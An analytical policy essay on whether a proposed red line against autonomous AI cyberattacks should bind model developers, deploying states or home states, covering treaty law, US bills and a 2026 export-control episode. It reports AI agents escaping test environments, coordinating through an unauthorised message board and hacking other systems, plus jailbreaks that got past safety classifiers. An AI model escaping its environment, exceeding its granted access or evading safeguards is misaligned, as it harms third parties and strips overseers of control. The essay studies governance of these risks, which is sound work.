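# Whether a Red Line on Autonomous AI Cyberattacks Should Bind Model Developers or the States That Use Them

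## What the proposed line says and who could be bound by it

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps of a computer intrusion without a person directing each step. Since 2024, scientists, former heads of state and civil-society groups have asked governments to draw a red line around such agents, meaning an agreed prohibition that holds whatever the benefits of crossing it. Other proposed red lines concern nuclear command, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that copy themselves.

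The proposals describe the event to be prevented more carefully than the party who must prevent it. That party could be the developer, meaning the company or other body that trains a model and decides whether and how to release it; the deploying state, which runs the agent through its agencies or people acting for it; or the home state, which has jurisdiction over the developer and would have to regulate it. A treaty could impose duties on all three, but the duties would cover different conduct, and a government willing to regulate a company might refuse any limit on its own intelligence service.

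### Two texts and their grammar

In March 2024, senior Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. The one on cyberattacks is that no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that lead to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

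The subject of that sentence is software, which cannot hold a legal duty, so the reader has to work out who could make the sentence true. The cyber line concerns what a system is able to do, whereas the statement's line on power-seeking concerns what a system does, saying it should not "take actions" to increase its influence unduly. A model with the prohibited ability therefore violates the cyber line even if nobody uses it. The developer that trains a model is best placed to decide what it can do. A spy agency that buys a finished model and uses it to attack a bank has not created the ability, though it may have added to it if it fitted the model with attack tools.

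The rest of the statement fits this reading. It puts the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Governments, as regulators, should register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, adopt globally aligned requirements, and make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Later proposals develop the capability threshold into a capability bar, a level of tested cyber ability at which a developer's duties begin. The opening sentence mentions unsafe "use" of AI alongside development and deployment, but no later passage restricts what a government's own agencies may do with a model.

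Other readers disagree about who the statement would bind. An account of the meeting from the research organisation FAR.AI, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, paraphrases the lines as a prohibition on developing such systems, which suggests that the duty falls on companies. The policy database AGORA, which hosts a copy of the statement, classifies it as applying mainly to government. Both readings are defensible because the statement asks governments to act, and the actions it requests would burden developers.

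The second text is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the non-profit The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. They launched it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 individual signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The call urges governments to reach an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", that would hold "all advanced AI providers" to shared thresholds. It contains no red line on cyberattacks.

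The cyber wording comes from the questions and answers on the campaign's website, also titled *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the organisers have revised since the launch. They offer it as an example and say that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line. It reads: "Prohibiting the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure." This wording prohibits a human act, the release of an agent. In most cases the developer will be the one who releases it, although a thief or a careless government laboratory could do so too. Because the wording covers only "uncontrolled" release, it does not apply to an intelligence service that runs an agent against a chosen target with its own officers watching.

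The organisers then make this slightly less clear by adding that the prohibition should cover at least three things, including autonomous attacks on hardened critical infrastructure through the "full kill-chain" (all the stages of an intrusion, from scouting the target to doing the damage). That wording doesn't specify the attacker, so read alone it would cover a state's operation as well as a criminal's.

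The organisers' classification of red lines also makes the cyber line look like a rule for developers. They divide red lines into limits on uses, meaning how people and organisations may employ AI, and limits on behaviours, meaning what AI systems can do. They list offensive cyber agents under behaviours, while nuclear launch authority and lethal autonomous weapons, both matters for armed forces, are under uses. They say AI companies have begun to implement the limits on behaviours through internal safety policies, and cite OpenAI's undertaking to halt development above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

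### Whom the proposers want to bind

The *Global Call* organisers describe several layers of enforcement. A binding treaty would harmonise the rules, so that companies could not escape them by moving to another country. National governments would translate the treaty into domestic law, license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could check compliance by AI systems "from any company or country". Most of this would require home states to control developers. Only the words "or country" suggest that inspectors might also examine a government's own systems, and the organisers do not elaborate.

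Specialists later tried to fill in the details. On 4 December 2025, 76 people from 16 countries discussed red lines behind closed doors at the Athens Roundtable, a conference in London. They included officials, academics, staff of national AI safety institutes and employees of frontier AI companies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the session and warns that its proposals attracted notable support but not full consensus.

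The participants counted autonomous attack planning, and the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws, among the unacceptable risks, but neither of the two red lines in the cyber chapter forbids an attack. One would ban the deployment of models able to communicate through hidden signals. The other would bar models that have not passed rigorous security audits from sensitive national or organisational data and infrastructure. Both are rules for people who build, supply or install models, so a state could attack a foreign hospital with an audited model without breaking either.

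The recommendations also focus more on companies than on states. Participants strongly agreed that independent third parties should be required to evaluate models before deployment. In the chapter on loss of control, participants wanted regulators to measure whether companies follow their own published safety policies. Most thought it unwise to wait for an ambitious treaty and preferred smaller steps: conditions in public procurement, model laws that countries could adapt, and coordinated enforcement of existing consumer and data protection rules. These steps work well for regulating companies but do much less to constrain a government's secret operations.

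In the report, states that use AI appear mainly as an obstacle. The Future Society records the expectation that governments and companies will cite national security to claim that superficial human oversight exempts them from a red line, and the fear that any military that limits itself will fall behind. Participants proposed red lines for armed forces on lethal weapons and nuclear launch, but not on cyber operations. This is probably partly because companies had already published thresholds that campaigners could build on, whereas the organisers of the *Global Call* cite no government that has done the same for its own cyber agents.

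### What became of the deadline

The call asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, but by early December there was no sign of one. In a more detailed plan, the organisers had set a more modest goal for that date. They wrote that a General Assembly resolution "could be initiated" by then, or willing states could issue a joint statement to launch treaty negotiations. Before that, states might endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance might set out a list in July. In their own account of progress, the organisers report six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no agreed line.

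The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July with delegations from 163 countries. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines there as one of four priorities. The co-chairs' summary listed gaps in access to AI, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation as the recurring themes, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Two months later the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for international red lines, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.

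In September, the Security Council also held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said there that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and China made some progress the same week with a narrow deal on AI incidents, but it falls far short of a prohibition.

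The nearest thing to a joint commitment came on 9 November with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policy makers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. The declaration sets no shared risk limits, and CeSIA, which helped organise the *Global Call*, complained that it was too weak.

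On 23 November Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That moves the target to late 2027, and a framework for managing risks is looser than a list of prohibitions. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI systems must also be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Athens participants had one large meeting left on their calendar, the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. The United States is the host, and its president told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

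### How an international rule reaches anyone

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. Even if its text said that no company shall train a certain kind of model, it would not normally bind companies directly. The states that joined would have to pass and enforce laws that do, which is called national implementation. International law makes an exception for individuals, who can be directly responsible for war crimes or genocide, but it has no general equivalent for firms. States can also regulate developers without a treaty, and some legislatures have begun to do so.

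For states there is a general body of rules on when they have committed a wrong under international law and what they then owe. Lawyers call it state responsibility. The standard statement is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles a state commits a wrongful act when two elements are present:

1. The conduct, which may be an action or a failure to act, is attributable to the state.
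2. The conduct breaches an international obligation that the state owes.

A state that meets both conditions must stop the conduct and make good the injury it caused.

Neither element is enough alone. A government agency's hacking is the state's own conduct, but it is lawful unless some rule forbids it. If a private company's model does severe damage abroad, the company's home state has not committed a wrong merely because the company is on its territory. The home state can still be responsible for failing to act if it had a duty to do so. The main candidate for such a duty is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from seriously harming other states.

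A new red line would supply the second element, an obligation that can be breached, but it would not change the first unless the drafters also changed the rules on whose conduct counts as a state's. A line with "no AI system" as its subject does not specify which state, if any, owes the obligation, so a court could not apply it as written.

### A hospital attack in two versions

In a hypothetical case, a company in state A trains a model with strong cyber skills. An agency of state B gives the model a goal and runs it on rented servers in state C. Acting as an autonomous cyber agent, the model works out how to break into a hospital network in state D and disables the network. A is the home state, B is the deploying state, and D is the injured state, whose rights the operation breaches.

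Investigators in D will first see traffic from C. With skill and luck, they may trace the commands to B and recognise the model from A. This is technical attribution, which means finding out who did it. Legal attribution is the separate step of treating the conduct as the act of a state. D may know exactly which people typed the commands and still have to show that they acted for B. In other cases the law may be clear, because a state agency's acts are the state's acts, but D lacks the evidence to prove that the agency was involved.

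In the variant, neither B nor any other state runs the agent. The company in A is testing the model's cyber skills before release when the agent leaves the test environment, passes through the same servers in C and disables the same hospitals in D. Technical attribution may now be easy, since the company has the logs. Legal attribution to A is harder, because a private company's conduct does not ordinarily count as an act of the state where it is based.

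Recent incidents closely resemble the variant. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel on AI described how agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

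The three proposed obligations sort the two versions as follows.

| Who owes the duty | State B's agency attacks the hospitals | The agent acts during the company's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, above a capability bar | Reaches the company, for how it trained, guarded or released the model. Does not reach B. | Reaches the company, if the duty covers testing as well as release. |
| Deploying state | Reaches B. | Reaches nobody. |
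| Home state, as regulator | Reaches A, if its laws or enforcement fell short. Does not reach B. | Reaches A, on the same condition. |

In the first version, the developer's position depends on how the agency got the model. The agency may have bought access under a false name, stolen the model, or downloaded an open-weight one, whose published parameters let anyone run it beyond the developer's control. A company that vetted its customers and guarded its servers could comply with every duty and still not prevent the attack on the hospitals. A is in a similar position if it passed and enforced sensible laws.

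The existing texts differ on which of the two versions they cover. Under the Beijing wording, the model crosses the line in both, and did so before any hospital was affected, because it already had the ability. The *Global Call*'s phrase about uncontrolled release fits the escaped test quite well but fits the deliberate attack badly, since B's agency kept control of its agent throughout. The Athens participants discussed a ban on deploying one class of models. If applied to cyber agents, that ban would not cover the escaped test, because the company had not yet deployed anything.

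State C is in none of the rows because it neither trained the model nor ran it, though its servers carried the attack in both versions. Any claim D has against C must rest on existing law.

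## The case for binding the companies that build the models

The first argument for binding developers is that a rule for deploying states would not cover the escaped test in the hospital case. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California, cites real escapes of this kind in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office. She complains that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms.

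Developers are also few. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Far more people run agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where about 17,000 people controlled some 1.5 million agent accounts. Moltbook had nothing to do with hacking, but it suggests how many people an authority would have to watch if it tried to control the use of agents but not their supply.

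A regulator can also test a model before the public gets it. The UK AI Security Institute did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, though it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. An inspector has no equivalent way to find out in advance what an intelligence agency will do with a model it already has.

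The developer usually learns of a model's new ability first, so it can act before anyone else. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. No law required that decision, and supporters of binding rules don't want to rely on the next company making the same one.

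Even a state's operation may run through a company's servers. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in 2025 groups linked to China used Anthropic's Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. A developer that hosts its own model can look for such use and cut it off. A duty on developers can therefore hamper a state that would never accept a limit on itself, but only while that state relies on a model hosted by a company that monitors its use.

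### Who makes the case

In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, made the political case to the leaders of the US Senate. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups ask that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards, that independent audits become mandatory, and that US states keep the right to go further than Congress. Their main reason is that they distrust AI companies, which they say have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They add that when transparency is voluntary, the companies decide how much to disclose.

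Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues from the example of social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants a law that puts independent monitors inside every AI company. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who works with Jacobs, makes the more modest demand that companies be able to show they have done due diligence before their systems go into wide use.

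Some developers partly agree. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that strong regulation should apply equally to all frontier developers. A company that already pays for expensive safeguards has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them too, but that does not make the argument wrong.

All of these advocates argue against leaving companies alone, but none argues for binding companies instead of states. Their reasoning would still hold if a treaty also bound intelligence agencies. They therefore give strong reasons for placing duties on developers but barely address whether those duties would be enough.

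### From the bar to the penalty

A capability-triggered duty has five parts: a threshold, a test of whether a model exceeds it, safeguards or a refusal to release the model if it does, a report when something goes wrong, and a penalty for developers that fail to do these things.

Drafters can define the threshold by what a model does in a test, but the choice of test affects which models are covered. The British results show that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated intrusion from start to finish in April, so it would have crossed a threshold set at that level. It probably would not have crossed one that required defeating an actively defended network, which is closer to the *Global Call* organisers' wording about hardened infrastructure.

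Another option is to set the bar by the harm a model might do. Anthropic did this in a draft bill it showed to members of Congress in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. A harm threshold is easier to explain to a legislator than a test score, but harder to apply, because someone has to predict the consequences of an attack that has not happened. An attack on one hospital's network might well fall below both figures.

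Companies have also set limits for themselves. OpenAI's threshold for halting development is a level of ability, whereas Anthropic set different limits for different users when it released one underlying model in two versions in June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. The company can change such limits whenever it likes, which is the main reason for wanting them in law.

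Lawmakers have to choose whether the government or private assessors should run the test. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, favours a competitive market of independent verifiers because he thinks fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Under Anthropic's draft, the labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. That condition removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

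The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent because there are so few labs. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the tester. The American tester, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, in the meantime, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

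If a model exceeds the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model to itself. Anthropic has described how it guarded Fable 5. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and it runs smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests and answers that look like harmful cyber work. Blocked requests go to a weaker model. The company also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, a policy it admits hurts it somewhat with customers.

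Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques that users find for getting round safeguards. A law that demanded perfect safeguards would thus amount to a ban on release, so the regulator has to decide how bad a failure must be before it counts as a breach. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun to draft a scale for this. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

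1. How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
2. For how many kinds of offensive task does it work?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

The first question is how a model compares with its competitors. If weaker models can already do the same thing, the score is low. A company can sensibly use this comparison to decide how urgently to fix a hole. It is flawed as a legal test because the permitted level of danger would rise as competing models became more capable, and each new release would be acceptable on the ground that the last one was nearly as dangerous.

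Reporting duties depend on what counts as an incident. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026. Under the federal draft, an event can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed. The state definitions require actual harm such as death, injury or property loss, but they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which the federal draft left out. If an agent broke out of a test and the company caught it before it damaged anything, a regulator would want to know, but a definition that requires harm could miss it. Anthropic's draft would also require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

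The penalty can be a fine, an order to stop, or liability to the people harmed. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm would attach consequences to breaking the other obligations, but also considers it the hardest part to turn into a workable standard. A hospital with a right to sue would not have to wait for an official to act, as it would with a fine or a stop order.

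### State laws and the three federal proposals

American states moved first, with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both bills were drafted partly in response to the controversy over an earlier California bill, SB 1047. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that their drafters had moved away from liability and towards transparency. Major developers would have to publish documents explaining how they assess and reduce risks and secure their models. Both bills are now law. They define a "large frontier developer" partly by revenue, which is at best a rough substitute for a capability bar, since a small company could train a model with strong cyber skills. They also count only deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident as catastrophic risks, so a long series of small intrusions by copies of the same agent might not qualify.

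The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and a Code of Practice sets out ways to meet them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of a consensus in state and international rules that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

Proposals in Congress would go further. In June, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the federal draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned the core of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties varied with the developer's size and included risk-management frameworks,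 independent audits and incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Two stronger texts followed in early December. None of the three has passed, and Hashim and colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal and status | Whom it would bind, and when | Who would test | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: introduced in July, since revised | Frontier developers, with duties that varied by size in the July version | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
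| MONITOR Act: introduced by Schiff on 3 December | Developers of advanced models, before release | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft published on 2 December by Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer | Frontier developers, before they deploy a model internally or externally | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block release; civil penalties; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

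The SAFE draft comes closest to covering the escaped test. Its evaluators would examine a model before the company used it internally, and its liability rule seems designed for an agent that attacks strangers by accident. If courts opened that rule to foreign victims, the hospital in D could sue the company in A. The rule would probably not help the hospital if state B ordered the attack, since B intended what the model did. Another weakness is that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

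These proposals also give officials more discretion than a red line would. Under MONITOR and SAFE, the government may refuse a dangerous model, but it may also approve one if it decides the benefits justify the danger. To turn such a law into a red line, Congress would have to write a fixed threshold into the statute and bar officials from approving any model above it. No sponsor has proposed that for cyber capabilities, perhaps because the government would itself be a customer for such models.

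### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government has already stopped a model once because of its cyber abilities, and it did so without any of these laws. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

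The department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that a particular export requires a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, from the export regulations, applies where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

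Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted that these powers extended that far. If the order covered the models themselves, and not just their parameters or source code, it was the first of its kind. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. A bill to give it power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The order applied to foreigners from every country, even though the rule on military intelligence is tied to particular countries.

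The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. That makes sense if officials cared more about who could use a model than about how well its developer had safeguarded it. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release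 of its new model GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce Fable 5's results from the Amazon report. If that is right, the order withdrew Fable 5 over a capability that competing models still offered.

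Critics objected more to the process than to the aim. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written while the order was in force, objected that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and some observers wondered whether officials had singled it out. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

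In his public explanation, Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That does not describe a cyber capability, and another developer could not use it to work out whether its own model was acceptable.

The episode is good evidence that governments can act quickly through developers. One letter to Anthropic was enough to withdraw a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, which no treaty among states could have done in an afternoon. This worked because Anthropic hosts its models; nobody can recall an open-weight model this way. The order is much weaker evidence that governments will stop the right models, because there was no published standard or agreed test, and nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

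Anthropic's draft bill would set a high capability bar. The company regarded the June finding as minor, and if it was, the government could not have used the draft's blocking power against Fable 5. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Companies will help write any capability bar because they understand the tests, but they also have an interest in setting it above what their next model can do.

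### Defenders and staged access

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the defenders who fix those flaws. Critics of imposing duties on developers can therefore argue that every safeguard takes a tool away from defenders, while a capable attacker will find another.

Anthropic's own account contains some evidence for this. The company set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The classifiers also block ambiguous work that a defender might need to do, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifier that helped end the June order flags even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. For two weeks, the order itself took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had built it for.

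The reply is staged access, in which the developer gives a model to vetted defenders before, or instead of, everyone else. The aim is for defenders to find and repair flaws before other people have a model that can exploit them. Anthropic set up its version, Project Glasswing, in April for Mythos Preview. The first members were organisations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the bank JPMorganChase. In June the company added 150 organisations in fifteen countries, bringing the total to about 200.

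Staged access answers much of the objection. A bar does not have to keep a model from defenders if the law sets lighter conditions for release to vetted users than for general release. Not every defender needs the model, either. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital outside Glasswing benefits once it installs the update. But the update does not fix mistakes in how the hospital set up its own network, which attackers can also exploit.

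The head start is also temporary. Anthropic expects more models with powerful cyber skills within months. Once another developer releases one without restrictions, attackers can use it while defenders outside the programme still lack access to the restricted model. A law on staged access would need to specify when the restricted stage ends, as well as who gets access during it.

At present, a developer and its home state make those choices together. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that the US government can abruptly reorganise access to such models on its own authority, and they want Europe to depend less on American ones. The return of Mythos 5 supports their conclusion. The organisations that regained access to it in June were American, and when Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide, Anthropic was still talking to the government about Glasswing's foreign partners.

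## The case for binding the states that use the agents

A developer's duties matter much less once a government has the model and can run it on its own machines. The government whose officials decided in June 2026 which organisations could use Mythos 5 has large cyber forces of its own, and a capability bar would not limit what those forces attacked. People who want to bind deploying states think the harm begins with a decision to use an agent against someone. A test of the model cannot show who will make that decision or whom they will target.

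States have also run some of the most damaging operations so far. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik et al., 2026) examines eleven of them. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which Western governments blame on North Korea, reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including those of Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya, which they blame on Russian military intelligence, did an estimated $10 billion of damage the same year. Both worms spread with the help of EternalBlue, a hacking tool that, by most accounts, was built by the US National Security Agency and then stolen. No AI company took any part, so a duty on developers would not have applied, whereas a rule on use would have applied to North Korea and Russia wherever they got the code.

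The other main argument is that only states can join a treaty, which reaches companies only through national implementation. A government can carry out a promise about its own conduct by ordering its agencies to comply, without defining a capability threshold or finding an evaluator. But those who favor binding states disagree about whether states need to promise anything new.

### The law that already applies

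Some think existing international law already covers autonomous cyberattacks, because it governs what one state does to another, whatever tool it uses. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which said that the UN Charter's rules on force apply regardless of the weapons employed. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a blueprint from a series of intergovernmental summits, affirms that states must develop and use military AI in accordance with international law. In *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies finds no significant opposition to that principle, though it expects difficulty in deciding who is responsible.

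The UN has a fuller framework of responsible state behaviour for cyber operations. In *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, Hurel traces it to formal negotiations that began in 2004. In 2015, a group of government experts reaffirmed that international law applies to cyberspace and proposed eleven norms. Under these norms, states should, among other things, refrain from intentionally damaging critical infrastructure, respond to requests for help, and not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. The rest of the framework covers threats, confidence-building and help for less capable countries. In its final report, the UN OEWG (2025), a working group open to every member state, reaffirmed the norms and the applicability of international law.

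The norms are voluntary, and Pawlak (2026), in *A UN Effect?*, stresses that they do little until governments put them into practice. The law is binding. Outside armed conflict, three of its rules matter most:

1. The UN Charter bans the use of force. Many states ask whether a cyber operation's scale and effects match those of a physical attack, so an agent that opened the gates of a dam might qualify and one that copied files would not.
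2. Under the rule of non-intervention, a state may not coerce another over matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or economic policy.
3. Sovereignty bars a state from exercising power on another's territory without consent, as when its police make an arrest abroad.

During an armed conflict, humanitarian law also forbids attacks on civilian objects. But Nayak and colleagues point out that the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, the best-known unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, disagreed about whether disabling a system without physical damage counts as an "attack".

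States disagree most about sovereignty. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that sovereignty adds any specific prohibition for cyber activity beyond the rule against intervention, but France's defence ministry said in 2019 that another state's penetration of French systems may itself breach sovereignty. The African Union's common position of 2024 is stricter and treats any unauthorised access by a state as unlawful, however little harm it does. Germany and Canada accept that sovereignty is a rule but would not apply it to negligible effects. The United States has avoided a firm answer, though the Pentagon's general counsel leaned towards the British view in 2020.

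The dispute makes little difference to the hospital case. If state B's agent disables hospitals in state D, B breaches D's sovereignty under the French, German and African views. A later British attorney general, Suella Braverman, reached a similar result in 2022 through the rule of non-intervention, giving disruption of essential medical care as an example of a breach.

The dispute matters much more if B's agent only enters the hospital's network, maps it and leaves a way back in. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American critical infrastructure, kept some of its access for at least five years. An intrusion like that is unlawful from the first login on the African view, but on the British view it is probably lawful until someone uses the access to coerce. Autonomous cyber agents are well suited to this kind of slow, patient work, so states may find them most useful for operations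 whose legality is especially unsettled.

Neutrality also has a drawback for anyone who wants a red line. A rule that ignores technology prohibits the hospital attack whether an agent or a team of officers carries it out, and permits a harmless intrusion in both cases. Existing law therefore doesn't prohibit autonomous attacks as such, though it already forbids much of the damage that worries the red line's supporters.

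Autonomy also makes some of the old rules harder to apply. Machine-learning systems can produce outcomes that are hard to trace to a specific human, as International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) notes. This is less of a problem for state responsibility than it sounds, because the injured state does not have to find a guilty officer, but it complicates rules that depend on purpose. The norm on critical infrastructure concerns intentional damage, and coercion usually implies an aim. If B sent its agent into a power company and the agent shut down a hospital on the way, B could say that it did not intend the shutdown. *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that the governance of AI in cyber operations does not clearly fit the existing framework.

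### What a new promise could require

Alternatively, governments could make a commitment about how they decide on operations, in addition to the rules about what they may do. This commitment could require them to have a human authorise each operation, to record the decision, and to be able to recall the agent.

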